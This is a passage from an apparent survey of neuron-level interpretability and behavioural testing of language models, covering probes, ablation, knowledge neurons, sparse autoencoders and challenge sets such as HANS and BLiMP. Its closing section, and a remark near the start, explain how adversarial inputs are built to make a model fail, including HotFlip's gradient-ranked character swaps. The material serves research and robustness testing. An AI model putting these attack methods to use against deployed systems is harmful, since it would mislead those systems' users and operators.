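The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to list the text that activates it most. In 2017, Kádár and colleagues took the 20 five-word stretches that activated each neuron most and looked for what those stretches had in common. In a network trained on image captions, one group of neurons responded to electronic items (camera, laptop, cables) and another to salad items. Such a list can only contain text from the corpus. Poerner and colleagues avoided this limit in 2018 by generating new text that maximized a neuron's activation, and found that a supposed "horse racing" neuron responded to racing in general.

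To start from the concept, a researcher can count how often the neuron and the concept coincide. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, describe a version of this that Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020. It marks every word on which the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, marks every word that belongs to the concept, and compares the two sets:

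IoU = (words in both sets) / (words in at least one set)

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose a text contains 100 plural nouns, and a neuron exceeds its threshold on 80 words, of which 60 are plural nouns. The two sets together contain 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 words, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. The score depends heavily on the threshold. If the concept were month names and the text had only ten of them, the IoU would be just 10/80, or 0.125, even if the neuron exceeded its threshold on all ten.

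Mu and Andreas also combined concepts with logical operators such as "and" and "not" to describe a neuron more precisely. One neuron in a model for natural language inference was sensitive to gender, and became active for "contradiction" when the first sentence contained "man". Someone who knows this can write inputs that trick the model.

### Ranking neurons with a probe

A linear probe gives each neuron a weight, so researchers can train one to predict a concept and rank the neurons by the size of their weights. The ranking depends on the penalty that training puts on large weights:

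L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(c | z(w)) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

Here z(w) holds the neurons' activations for the word w, c is the correct label, and θ holds the weights. The first term is the prediction error. The L1 penalty, ‖θ‖₁, is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty, ‖θ‖₂², is the sum of their squares. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strengths of the two penalties.

Suppose neurons A and B both track plural nouns, B a little less reliably, and the probe's weights on them must add up to 1. Putting all the weight on A gives a penalty of 1 under either L1 or L2. Splitting it equally gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 under L1 but 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 under L2. Including B doesn't reduce the L1 penalty, so B tends to end up with a weight of zero. It does reduce the L2 penalty, so the probe spreads the weight over both. L1 therefore picks out a few specialised neurons, while L2 picks out groups of neurons that behave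 alike.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used both penalties together, a combination called elastic net. They tried many strengths and set both λs to 0.00001. With this setting, the probe labelled English parts of speech with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 94.0% without any penalty. Many other settings gave similar accuracy. Since the penalties directly affect the ranking, accuracy can't show which ranking is right.

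With this method they found that a translation network spread nouns, verbs and adjectives over several dozen neurons each, but had only a couple for the months of the year. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports a similar contrast in newer models, where verbs involve many neurons and interjections involve few.

The probes were not much more accurate than a baseline that gave each word its most frequent tag. On English parts of speech, the probe on the translation network scored 93.5% in the main test, against 91.6% for the baseline. On French word forms it scored 88.0%, below the baseline's 89.5%. Some of the highly ranked neurons may therefore help the probe recognise particular words and have little to do with grammar.

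### Gaussian probes

A neuron's usefulness may also depend on which other neurons the probe has, and ranking by weight doesn't account for this. One could instead add neurons one at a time, always choosing the one that helps most, but an ordinary probe must be retrained for every candidate. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) estimates that choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons this way would require training about 38,400 probes for a single property.

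They avoided this by assuming that the vectors for each value of a property, such as past tense, follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions):

p(v | h_C) ∝ p(v) · N(h_C; μ_v,C, Σ_v,C)

Here v is the value, C is the chosen set of neurons, h_C contains their activations, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for that value. The probe for a different set of neurons uses the matching entries of μ and Σ, so training once covers every possible set.

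Across 36 languages, predicting a typical grammatical property reasonably well required about 35 neurons from the last layer of multilingual BERT, or about ten dimensions of fastText. Sajjad and colleagues give the fastText figure as two, which seems to be a misreading. Two fastText dimensions provided about twice as much information as two BERT neurons, but predictions from fastText kept improving up to about ten dimensions.

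These numbers depend on the Gaussian assumption, which is wrong for some neurons. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found pairs of fastText dimensions that were informative about grammatical number in Portuguese, but their probe didn't select them because their values weren't Gaussian. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) introduces probes that generally beat the linear method, and confirms that the Gaussian model gets worse when it has to include certain dimensions.

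### Switching neurons off and changing their values

None of these rankings shows whether the model uses the neurons. Researchers test this with ablation, in which they set chosen neurons to zero or another fixed value and measure how much the output changes.

Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons in their translation networks by how strongly each correlated with a neuron in a separately trained network, on the theory that different networks will all learn what the task requires. Zeroing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 BLEU points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Zeroing neurons in the order a probe ranked them for parts of speech or word meaning did less damage. The top neurons in the cross-network ranking included several that tracked a word's position in the sentence, and others that tracked punctuation, conjunctions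 and determiners.

Sajjad and colleagues conclude that position and closed classes of words, such as conjunctions and determiners, are more critical to the output than linguistic concepts. That goes a bit far, because those word classes are linguistic concepts too. Zero also isn't a neutral value for every neuron. One of the position neurons was negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and positive at the end, so setting it to zero gives every word the value of a word in the middle.

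Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, also changed neurons to get a particular result. This step used labels, unlike their search for important neurons. For each neuron in the encoder, they fitted a small model that predicted the tense of the translated verb. They then took the neuron that predicted tense best, set it to a value based on its averages for past and present verbs, and translated the sentence again.

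| Change in English–Spanish translation | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Grammatical number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

When the tense change failed, the translation usually had no tensed word in that place (25% of the past verbs and 42% of the present ones). At the best setting, the intervention lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. Bau and colleagues suspect that number and gender are harder to control because the network spreads them over more neurons.

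They also looked for counterparts of a tense neuron from an English–Arabic network. The closest match in the French networks had an absolute correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.51 in the Chinese networks and 0.33 in networks that only copied English. Chinese verbs don't usually mark tense, and copying doesn't require knowledge of it, so the neuron seems to develop when the task requires information about tense.

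### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons behind single facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They searched the small network that follows attention in each layer of BERT base, which has 3,072 inner neurons. For a prompt like "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron by its effect on the probability P of the correct answer:

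Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

w̄ is the neuron's normal activation. The method raises the neuron from zero to w̄ in 20 small steps, measures at each step how fast P changes, and adds up the results. Other neurons keep their normal values. Dai and colleagues repeated this with several wordings of each fact and kept the high-scoring neurons that most of the wordings shared, in order to exclude neurons that respond to the phrasing.

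"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact in BERT. This average is weak evidence of how BERT stores facts, because the cut-off for selecting neurons was adjusted until the average fell between two and five. The effects of changing the neurons are more informative. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for high activation changed it by less than 2%. Most of the probability remained without the knowledge neurons, so BERT must also rely on others.

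Some knowledge neurons probably represent a type of fact rather than a single fact. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing these neurons' output weights. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for the new one. This made the new answer BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% when they edited random neurons. But a random neuron may be barely active on the prompt, in which case editing its output weights would have little effect. Editing other strongly active neurons would have been a better control.

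*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search for knowledge neurons to models that process images and text. It checks whether suppressing the neurons removes the target knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact. Both checks are necessary because an earlier method did best at preserving other knowledge, but its neurons also had less effect on the target knowledge.

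### Redundant neurons

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) tested how many neurons duplicate each other. By their count, BERT base has 9,984 neurons, with 768 in each of its twelve layers and another 768 in the input embeddings. They grouped neurons whose activations were strongly correlated, kept one random neuron from each group, and trained classifiers for eleven tasks on the neurons that remained. They could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's, another Transformer, without lowering average accuracy.

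They could discard more neurons for a single task. They used the elastic-net ranking to find the smallest set of neurons that kept at least 97% of the classifier's full performance. In BERT, this set contained 750 neurons for labelling short phrases, 290 for labelling parts of speech, 30 for classifying sentiment, and ten for recognising duplicate questions. At least 92% of the neurons were therefore unnecessary for each of these tasks.

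The very small sets for sentiment and duplicate questions are less surprising given that Dalvi and colleagues had already fine-tuned BERT on each task, so those few neurons may already encode the task's answer. They dropped neurons only from the classifier's input. BERT still used all of its neurons to compute its later layers, so the study doesn't show that BERT would work with 15% of them.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, switched off neurons inside a running model. In most of their tests on multilingual BERT, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the words the model predicted. These words were easy to predict, however, because they were visible in the input.

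### Scoring a method by its own standard

Researchers had usually evaluated a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top-ranked ones, often the same kind of probe that had produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov objected that the resulting accuracy reflects the quality of both the ranking and the probe. They compared linear and Gaussian probes on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, and tested each probe on the other's ranking as well as its own.

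In some combinations, the Gaussian probe did better with random neurons, or even with its own lowest-ranked neurons, than the linear probe did with its highest-ranked ones. The Gaussian probe was also less selective on control tasks, so part of its advantage came from memorizing words. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own.

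They also proposed a ranking called Probeless, which needs no classifier. It scores neurons by the differences between their average values:

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

Here q(z) is the average vector for words with the value z, such as singular, and the sum covers all pairs of values. To see which neurons the model used, they shifted the top-ranked neurons from one value's average towards the other's and let the model finish its prediction. A success had to change only the property in question, for example "makes" to "made" but not to "prepared". The results for layer 12 were:

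| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60 neurons) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The shift also worked far better than ablation. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons changed the gender correctly in 37% of cases, while zeroing the same 50 never changed it correctly. Canby and colleagues later found that swapping a property similarly worked better than deleting it.

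Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless is better at finding neurons the model uses, but their test has a version of the problem they criticized. Probeless chooses the neurons with the largest differences between averages, and the intervention changes each neuron in proportion to that difference. The intervention therefore tends to change the Probeless set more than another set of the same size, which may also explain why Probeless caused more errors of other kinds.

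Fan and colleagues tried to build a common test in 2023. Because nobody knows the correct neurons for a concept, they combined the rankings from six methods and scored each method by how much its top neurons overlapped with the combined ranking. For parts of speech in BERT, Probeless scored 0.53, elastic net 0.51, L1 0.47, IoU and L2 about 0.36 each, the Gaussian probe 0.17 and a random choice 0.02.

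Fan and colleagues report that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but only some pairs did, such as Probeless and elastic net (66%) or elastic net and L1 (64%). L2 shared at most 29% with any other method. Voting also favours methods that resemble each other, and three of the six were the same linear probe with different penalties. The score is best understood as a measure of agreement, because a method that found correct neurons the others had missed would score low. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely with a diverse set of methods.

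### From groups of neurons to sparse autoencoders

The first open problem Sajjad and colleagues raised was that neurons work in groups, while most methods examine them one at a time. There are too many possible groups to test them all. Elastic net takes groups into account, but nobody had checked how well it finds them. Sajjad and colleagues suggested trying evolutionary algorithms. A related difficulty is that many neurons are polysemous, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

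A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent months as (1, 0), numbers as (−0.5, 0.87) and negation as (−0.5, −0.87). Each neuron is active for more than one concept, so neither has a clear meaning, but each concept has its own direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people saw patterns in random directions of BERT about as often as in its neurons, which also suggests that single neurons aren't special.

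Sparse autoencoders look for such directions without labels. Fan and colleagues mention them briefly, citing work from 2023 by Bricken and colleagues, who used one to separate the meanings of polysemous neurons. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder turns a model's vector h into a longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

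The Ws and bs are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The last term is the L1 penalty again, but applied to the features' activations instead of a probe's weights, so only a few features are active for any one word. In the example, three features that each measure how far h points in one of the three directions would separate the concepts completely. For a month, the three measurements would be 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0.

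Each feature corresponds to a weighted group of neurons, so training finds the groups without researchers having to test every combination. Researchers still have to work out what each feature means, often from the text that activates it most. That text can mislead them in the same ways as it does with neurons.

An ordinary probe has an advantage when labels exist. To detect past tense, for example, it can learn the most useful direction from the full vector. An autoencoder trained without that label may split past tense over several features or lose it when it reconstructs the vector imperfectly. Its features can't contain information that the original vector lacks, although the ReLU step could make some of that information easier for a simple classifier to use. The stronger case for sparse autoencoders is that they can find concepts nobody thought to label, which a probe cannot do.

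## Challenge sets as behavioral tests

A challenge set needs only inputs and the model's answers to them, whereas probes, ablation and sparse autoencoders need access to the numbers inside a network. Researchers choose inputs on which a model that follows the intended rule would answer differently from one that follows a shortcut, then check which answers the model gives. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, point out that their test would work just as well on a system of hand-written rules, which has no vectors for a probe to read. The drawback is that a challenge set doesn't show how the model arrives at its answers.

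### Subject-verb agreement from the outside

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) built 1.35 million examples by cutting off Wikipedia sentences before a present-tense verb. The task was to decide whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet ___", "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun that stands between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. They kept 90% of the sentences for testing so that the test set would contain enough examples of even rare constructions.

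A small LSTM trained directly to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural was wrong only 0.83% of the time. That alone doesn't show mastery of grammar, because a network given only the common nouns of each sentence was wrong just 4.2% of the time. Most sentences are easy because the subject is right next to the verb. With four attractors (nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number), the full network was wrong 17.6% of the time and the nouns-only networks up to 84%. An ordinary sample of text would have hidden this difference almost completely.

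Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM only to predict the next word, then checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, for example "are" over "is" after a plural subject. It was wrong in 6.78% of cases overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A much larger Google language model was wrong in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words is not enough to learn agreement, and Belinkov and Glass repeated in their survey that the harder cases require direct supervision.

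Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues overturned this conclusion in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (2018). Using the same test, they found that LSTMs do learn agreement if they have enough capacity. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, since the Google model had 8,192 units in each layer and still failed. But the conflicting results show that failing a behavioral test is evidence about one trained model, and much weaker evidence about what its architecture or training objective can achieve.

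Probes and challenge sets support different conclusions about agreement:

| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the subject's number from the state before the verb | The state contains the number | Whether the model uses it to choose the verb |
| A probe fails to read it | This type of probe cannot extract it | Whether the state contains it in another form |
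| The model chooses the right verb despite attractors | It does more than copy the nearest noun | Whether it has anything like a syntax tree |
| The model chooses the wrong verb | It does not apply the rule reliably to such sentences | Whether it lost the number or failed to use it |

Answering the last question requires examining the model's internals, as Giulianelli and colleagues did when they traced wrong verb forms back to the model's states at the subject and corrected those states.

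### Test suites before neural networks

Challenge sets are older than the models in this literature. The FraCaS test suite of 1996 covered problems of meaning such as quantifiers, plurals and ellipsis. In the same year, Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, in *TSNLP*, described a European project that had written about 5,000 test items each for English, French and German. They named four properties that distinguish a test suite from a collection of natural text:

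- systematicity, because the items cover each phenomenon in an orderly way
- control over the data, through a small vocabulary and short sentences that each test one thing
- negative data, meaning ungrammatical items
- exhaustivity.

The project made the ungrammatical items by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words, so "He saw the boy" became "He the boy saw". About two thirds of the English items were ungrammatical. The project also tried its French items on a commercial grammar checker, which handled agreement well but often missed other errors.

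Belinkov and Glass report that test suites then went out of fashion for a couple of decades, and speculate that large-scale scoring of statistical systems replaced them. Sets from after the revival usually focus on a few properties instead of trying to be exhaustive. Belinkov and Glass compare them by the five criteria in their table SM2 (task, phenomena, languages, size and construction) and by how researchers evaluate performance.

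Larger challenge sets tend to cover fewer phenomena. A program can produce 97,000 examples of five kinds of error, while a mostly hand-built translation suite by Burchardt and colleagues covers 120 phenomena with up to 10,000 examples.

### Comparing two sentences

The 97,000 examples come from Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*. His method takes advantage of the fact that a neural translation system can assign a probability to any translation, including one it would never write itself. It works as follows:

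1. Take an English sentence and its human translation into German from a standard test set.
2. Use a parser and a program for German word forms to find a suitable construction in the translation.
3. Introduce exactly one error. For "that the plan will be approved", the correct German ends in "wird", and the altered version has the plural "werden".
4. Have the system score both versions, and count a success if the human translation gets the higher score.

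With S for the source sentence, T for the human translation and T′ for the altered one,

accuracy = (pairs where p(T | S) > p(T′ | S)) / (all pairs)

Sennrich normalized the probabilities by length, and compared three systems that split text into units of different sizes:

| System | BLEU (2016 test set) | Subject-verb agreement | Verb particles | Missing negation | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
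| Word pieces to word pieces | 26.7 | 93.4 | 91.1 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| Word pieces to characters | 26.0 | 91.2 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 98.6 |
| Characters to characters | 26.2 | 91.5 | 86.7 | 89.3 | 98.3 |
| Human ceiling (estimate) | | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.5 | 99.0 |

The systems have nearly equal BLEU scores. On the pairs, however, the systems that write single characters are better at spelling unfamiliar names and worse at grammar, especially over long distances. When more than 15 words separated subject and verb, the word-piece system was 90.7% accurate on agreement and the character system was 82.3% accurate. All three systems were also more likely to accept a translation that had lost a "not" than one that had gained one, where their accuracy was 97.9% to 98.5%. Losing a "not" barely changes the BLEU score, because only one word is missing.

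Sennrich states that the test compares two given translations and doesn't show what the system would produce itself. For example, the character-level system gave a higher score to a translation that wrongly used a plural verb for the footballer Robert Lewandowski, but its own translation of the same English sentence used a different word order and the correct verb. The method also needs the system's probabilities, so it doesn't work on a service that returns only text.

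*BLiMP* (2019) applies the same kind of comparison to English language models, without a source sentence. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, grouped into 12 phenomena. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". Linguists wrote templates, a program filled them with words, and crowd workers checked the results. The crowd workers' combined judgments agreed with 96.4% of the labels, according to *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026).

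Scoring conventions differ slightly: *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) compares the log-probability per token, while many other studies use the probability of the whole sentence. The two methods can give different results if one sentence splits into more tokens than the other. Ungrammatical items are used again, but in a weaker role than in 1996. Lehmann and colleagues wanted a system to recognize that a sentence was wrong, whereas a language model only has to assign the wrong sentence a lower score than the correct one to pass a minimal pair.

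### What BERT got wrong

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) built three small test sets from experiments on human readers. BERT had to predict the final word of each item. Each experiment had found information that people use when they have time to complete a sentence, but that has little effect on a fast brain response to the next word.

The first set requires common sense. Given a passage in which snow had blocked the drive and Albert's father handed him a ___, BERT large predicted "note", "letter" and "gun". It still gave the expected word a higher probability than two inappropriate ones in 79.4% of the 34 items, but by more than 0.01 in only 58.8%. The second set reverses roles, as in "which customer the waitress had served" and "which waitress the customer had served". BERT large gave the verb a higher probability in the sensible order in 86.4% of 88 items, and by more than 0.01 in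 43.2%.

The negation set produced the best-known result. Both sizes of BERT gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" in "A robin is a ___", and were correct on every affirmative sentence of this kind. They also gave "bird" the higher probability in "A robin is not a ___", and made the same mistake on every negated sentence.

Ettinger found that BERT large, despite its score of 0%, was right about all the negated sentences in a small extra set of more natural statements, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". She suspects that such statements are more common in the training text. BERT learned to predict what people write, and people rarely write "A robin is not a tree". The 0% score is strong evidence that BERT's word predictions do not track truth, but it doesn't show that BERT's vectors for a sentence and its negation are alike.

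McCoy and colleagues tested models trained on MultiNLI for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. They suspected that these models accepted a hypothesis if all its words appeared in the premise, if it was an unbroken stretch of the premise, or if it was a complete clause within the premise. Their challenge set, HANS, has 30,000 examples generated from templates, and these shortcuts give the wrong answer on half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

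BERT base scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, BERT and three other models were almost always right when the shortcuts gave the correct answer, but mostly scored below 10% when the shortcuts gave the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 39% when the hypothesis rearranged a phrase with "and", but 0% when it swapped subject and object, such as changing "The doctor saw the lawyer" to "The lawyer saw the doctor".

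Other work had found BERT good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think BERT probably had this information but had not learned that it mattered for inference. A probe for subjects would presumably have succeeded on this model, so its result would not have predicted the 0% score.

### Blaming the model or the data

A model can hardly learn that a shortcut fails without counterexamples in its training data. In MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise, which a model could use as a different shortcut.

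McCoy et al. then added 30,000 examples built like HANS to the MultiNLI training data, enlarging it by about 8%, and retrained the models. Most of them then did very well on HANS. The exception was a model that ignores word order and so could not solve some of the cases. However, the training data only partly explained the firstHANS results. After the original training, a model that received a syntax tree with each sentence had done better on cases testing two of the shortcuts, so MultiNLI did contain some useful evidence.

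Success after retraining also does not prove that a model has learned the rule. In another run, McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the added examples. BERT did well on several of these types but scored 0% on passives where the hypothesis follows from the premise, as "The actor advised the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer was advised by the actor". The added examples had included only passives where the hypothesis did not follow, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut from them.

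Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned retraining into a diagnostic procedure in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tune a model on a small number of challenge examples, then test it again on both the challenge set and the original test set. There are three main outcomes:

- The model now does well on both, which suggests that the original training data lacked such examples.
- It still fails the challenge set, which points to a weakness of the model.
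- It improves on the challenge set but gets worse on the original test, which suggests that the two sets differ in some other way, for example in their labels.

They applied this to existing challenge sets for inference and reading comprehension. Some sets stopped being difficult after models trained on a few examples from them, while others stayed hard, so equally low scores had different causes. The procedure is a useful check, but improvement after training needs careful interpretation. As BERT's results on passive sentences show, a model trained on a few hundred examples from one template may learn only the template.

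### Natural sentences and fair standards

Templates give researchers control over vocabulary and structure, but the sentences can be odd. HANS contains "The judge by the actor stopped the banker", and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's templates often produce sentences with implausible meanings and little structural variety. A model may fail on such sentences because they are strange.

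One way to build a challenge set is to start from real test examples. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits that usually change the correct answer. For example, editing "The letters from the lawyer were kind" to "The letters from the lawyer were anything but kind" should change the label from positive to negative. They did this for ten data sets, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items. Hand editing keeps the language natural, but it is slow and depends on which edits the experts think of.

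CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, combines templates with edits. Testers fill in a grid that pairs abilities, such as handling negation or names, with three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one person's name with another. A directional test makes a change that should push the answer a certain way. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not make its rating more positive. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

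Belinkov and Glass say that whether hard cases are a fair standard depends on the goal. Someone choosing a translation system for everyday use may reasonably care more about average performance. But sentences where shortcuts fail are the relevant evidence for whether a model has learned a rule.

Human scores help show whether a test is reasonable. Crowd workers got 76% of a HANS sample right, below the 92% another study had measured on MultiNLI, so HANS is hard for people too. But they were about equally accurate when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) and when it didn't (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. The difficulty of the sentences alone therefore doesn't explain the models' lopsided errors.

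### Five answers about one phenomenon

Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, compared five methods on a single phenomenon, negative polarity items. These are words like "ever" that normally appear only with a negation, a question or something similar. "The lawyer hasn't ever replied" is fine, but "The lawyer has ever replied" is not.

Three of the five methods use a classifier trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable. One tests it on single sentences, another requires it to judge both sentences in a minimal pair correctly, and the third requires only that it score the better sentence higher. The fourth method uses BERT's own word predictions, with no further training. The fifth is probing, for example for whether the item is within the scope of the negation (the part of the sentence the negation affects).

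The results varied widely with the method, which is unsurprising given how the classifier tests are scored. Suppose the classifier gives the good sentence 0.9 and the bad one 0.7, and labels anything above 0.5 acceptable. It labels one of the two sentences correctly. It fails the strict test on pairs, which requires both labels to be correct, but passes the lenient one, which only requires the good sentence to score higher. Depending on which measure it used, a report could describe the same BERT as competent, mediocre or incompetent.

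Probes were also better at detecting the polarity item and its licenser than at detecting whether the item was in the licenser's scope. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that BERT has significant knowledge of the phenomenon and that researchers need several methods to measure it. Most work since then has nevertheless settled on one method, minimal pairs, which *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) calls the most common way to evaluate the syntax of language models. Researchers usually score these pairs by the lenient criterion.

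### From English to a hundred languages

In 2019, Belinkov and Glass called for challenge sets in languages other than English and for tasks besides inference and translation. CheckList and the contrast sets soon covered other tasks, including sentiment and reading comprehension. Work on other languages took longer but has progressed further. Researchers built sets of minimal pairs for Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch and others by translating BLiMP's templates, collecting examples from linguistics papers or altering natural sentences. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) added Georgian.

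*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) is the largest set, with 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, all on agreement between subjects and verbs or participles. A program takes sentences from the Universal Dependencies treebanks and changes the number, person or gender of a word, after first checking that the change produces an error. In the Dutch treebanks, 98.9% of plural subjects that precede their verb have a plural verb. In Turkish only 16.1% do, because marking the plural on the verb is optional, so the program discards that condition.

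Of 42 models, the base versions of Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (27 billion) did best, averaging 90.2% each. Both scored about 98% on the languages most common on the web, but 81.1% and 78.3% on the least common ones. On 14 languages, small models trained on a single language did significantly better than all the large ones. Training a model to chat lowered its score by about 3 points.

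Nine years after Linzen and colleagues' study, attractors still made models less certain of the right verb form, but distance alone did not. Models also made more mistakes when the correct verb form had more tokens than the wrong one, a difference unrelated to grammar.

*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes MultiBLiMP as fairly simple, and agreement, which it tests, is among the easier phenomena. On Japanese sentences with long-range dependencies, some models had scored as low as 17%, where chance is 50%. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) chose a harder phenomenon, the negative polarity items that Warstadt and colleagues had studied. They made 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages, mostly from treebanks.

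Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters averaged 97.9%, and all twelve multilingual models exceeded 98% on English. Icelandic was the hardest language, averaging 77.7%. On the 28 languages that both sets cover, six models averaged 89.7% on polarity items and 94.4% on agreement, but the difference nearly disappeared for the strongest models.

High scores on minimal pairs can still be misleading. Güven and colleagues trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, and it solved about two thirds of the pairs. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs it solved and 87.7% on the rest. The nouns-only network revealed the same problem in 2016, and a simple baseline is still the best protection against it.

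Speakers also reviewed samples of the pairs, and in 9.6% of their judgments (30% for English) they found that a pair lacked the intended error. The rate for the whole set was probably lower, because a third of the typical sample was pairs on which models had most strongly favoured the wrong sentence. Güven and colleagues then corrected or removed the faulty items, which would otherwise have caused some models to lose points for correct answers.

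Researchers now also use minimal pairs to study the inside of models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses BLiMP and several sets in other languages to look for units in seven language models that respond to grammatical errors. Pairs that differ in a single word are useful for this because any difference in the activations must come from that word.

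## Adversarial examples for text

Researchers usually write a challenge set once and give every model the same items. They make adversarial examples by searching for the smallest change to an input that makes a particular model fail. The idea comes from computer vision, where changes too slight for people to see can make a classifier mislabel an image. Belinkov and Glass state the goal as

min ‖x − x′‖ over x′, such that f(x) = l, f(x′) = l′ and l ≠ l′

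Here f is the model, x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and l and l′ are the labels the model gives them.

An image is a list of numbers, so subtracting one image from another gives a distance, and the gradient shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. Neither step works directly on text. Changing "The letters from the lawyer were kind" to "The letters from the lawyer were unkind" adds only two characters but reverses the meaning, while "The lawyer wrote kind letters" keeps much of the meaning but looks quite different. Words also can't be changed by tiny amounts, as pixels can. A researcher can change a word's vector instead, but the new vector usually matches no word, and the nearest real word may not fit the sentence.

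Belinkov and Glass sort attacks by what the attacker knows about the model, whether the attack is targeted, which unit of text it changes, and the task. They say that a targeted attack, which aims for a specific wrong output, typically requires access to the model's parameters. Most attacks in their survey change characters or words, and most tasks are classification, reading comprehension or translation. The unit probably matters most for learning about a model. A misspelling tests how the model handles unfamiliar strings, a synonym tests whether it treats similar words alike, and an added sentence tests whether it can tell relevant text from irrelevant text.

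### With and without gradients

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, kept the gradient but used it only to choose among real edits. Their model reads each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the alphabet. Replacing character a with b removes the 1 at a and puts one at b, so the estimated change in the loss J is

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x^(b) − ∂J/∂x^(a)

One backward pass through the network supplies all these derivatives, so the attacker can rank every possible replacement without trying each one.

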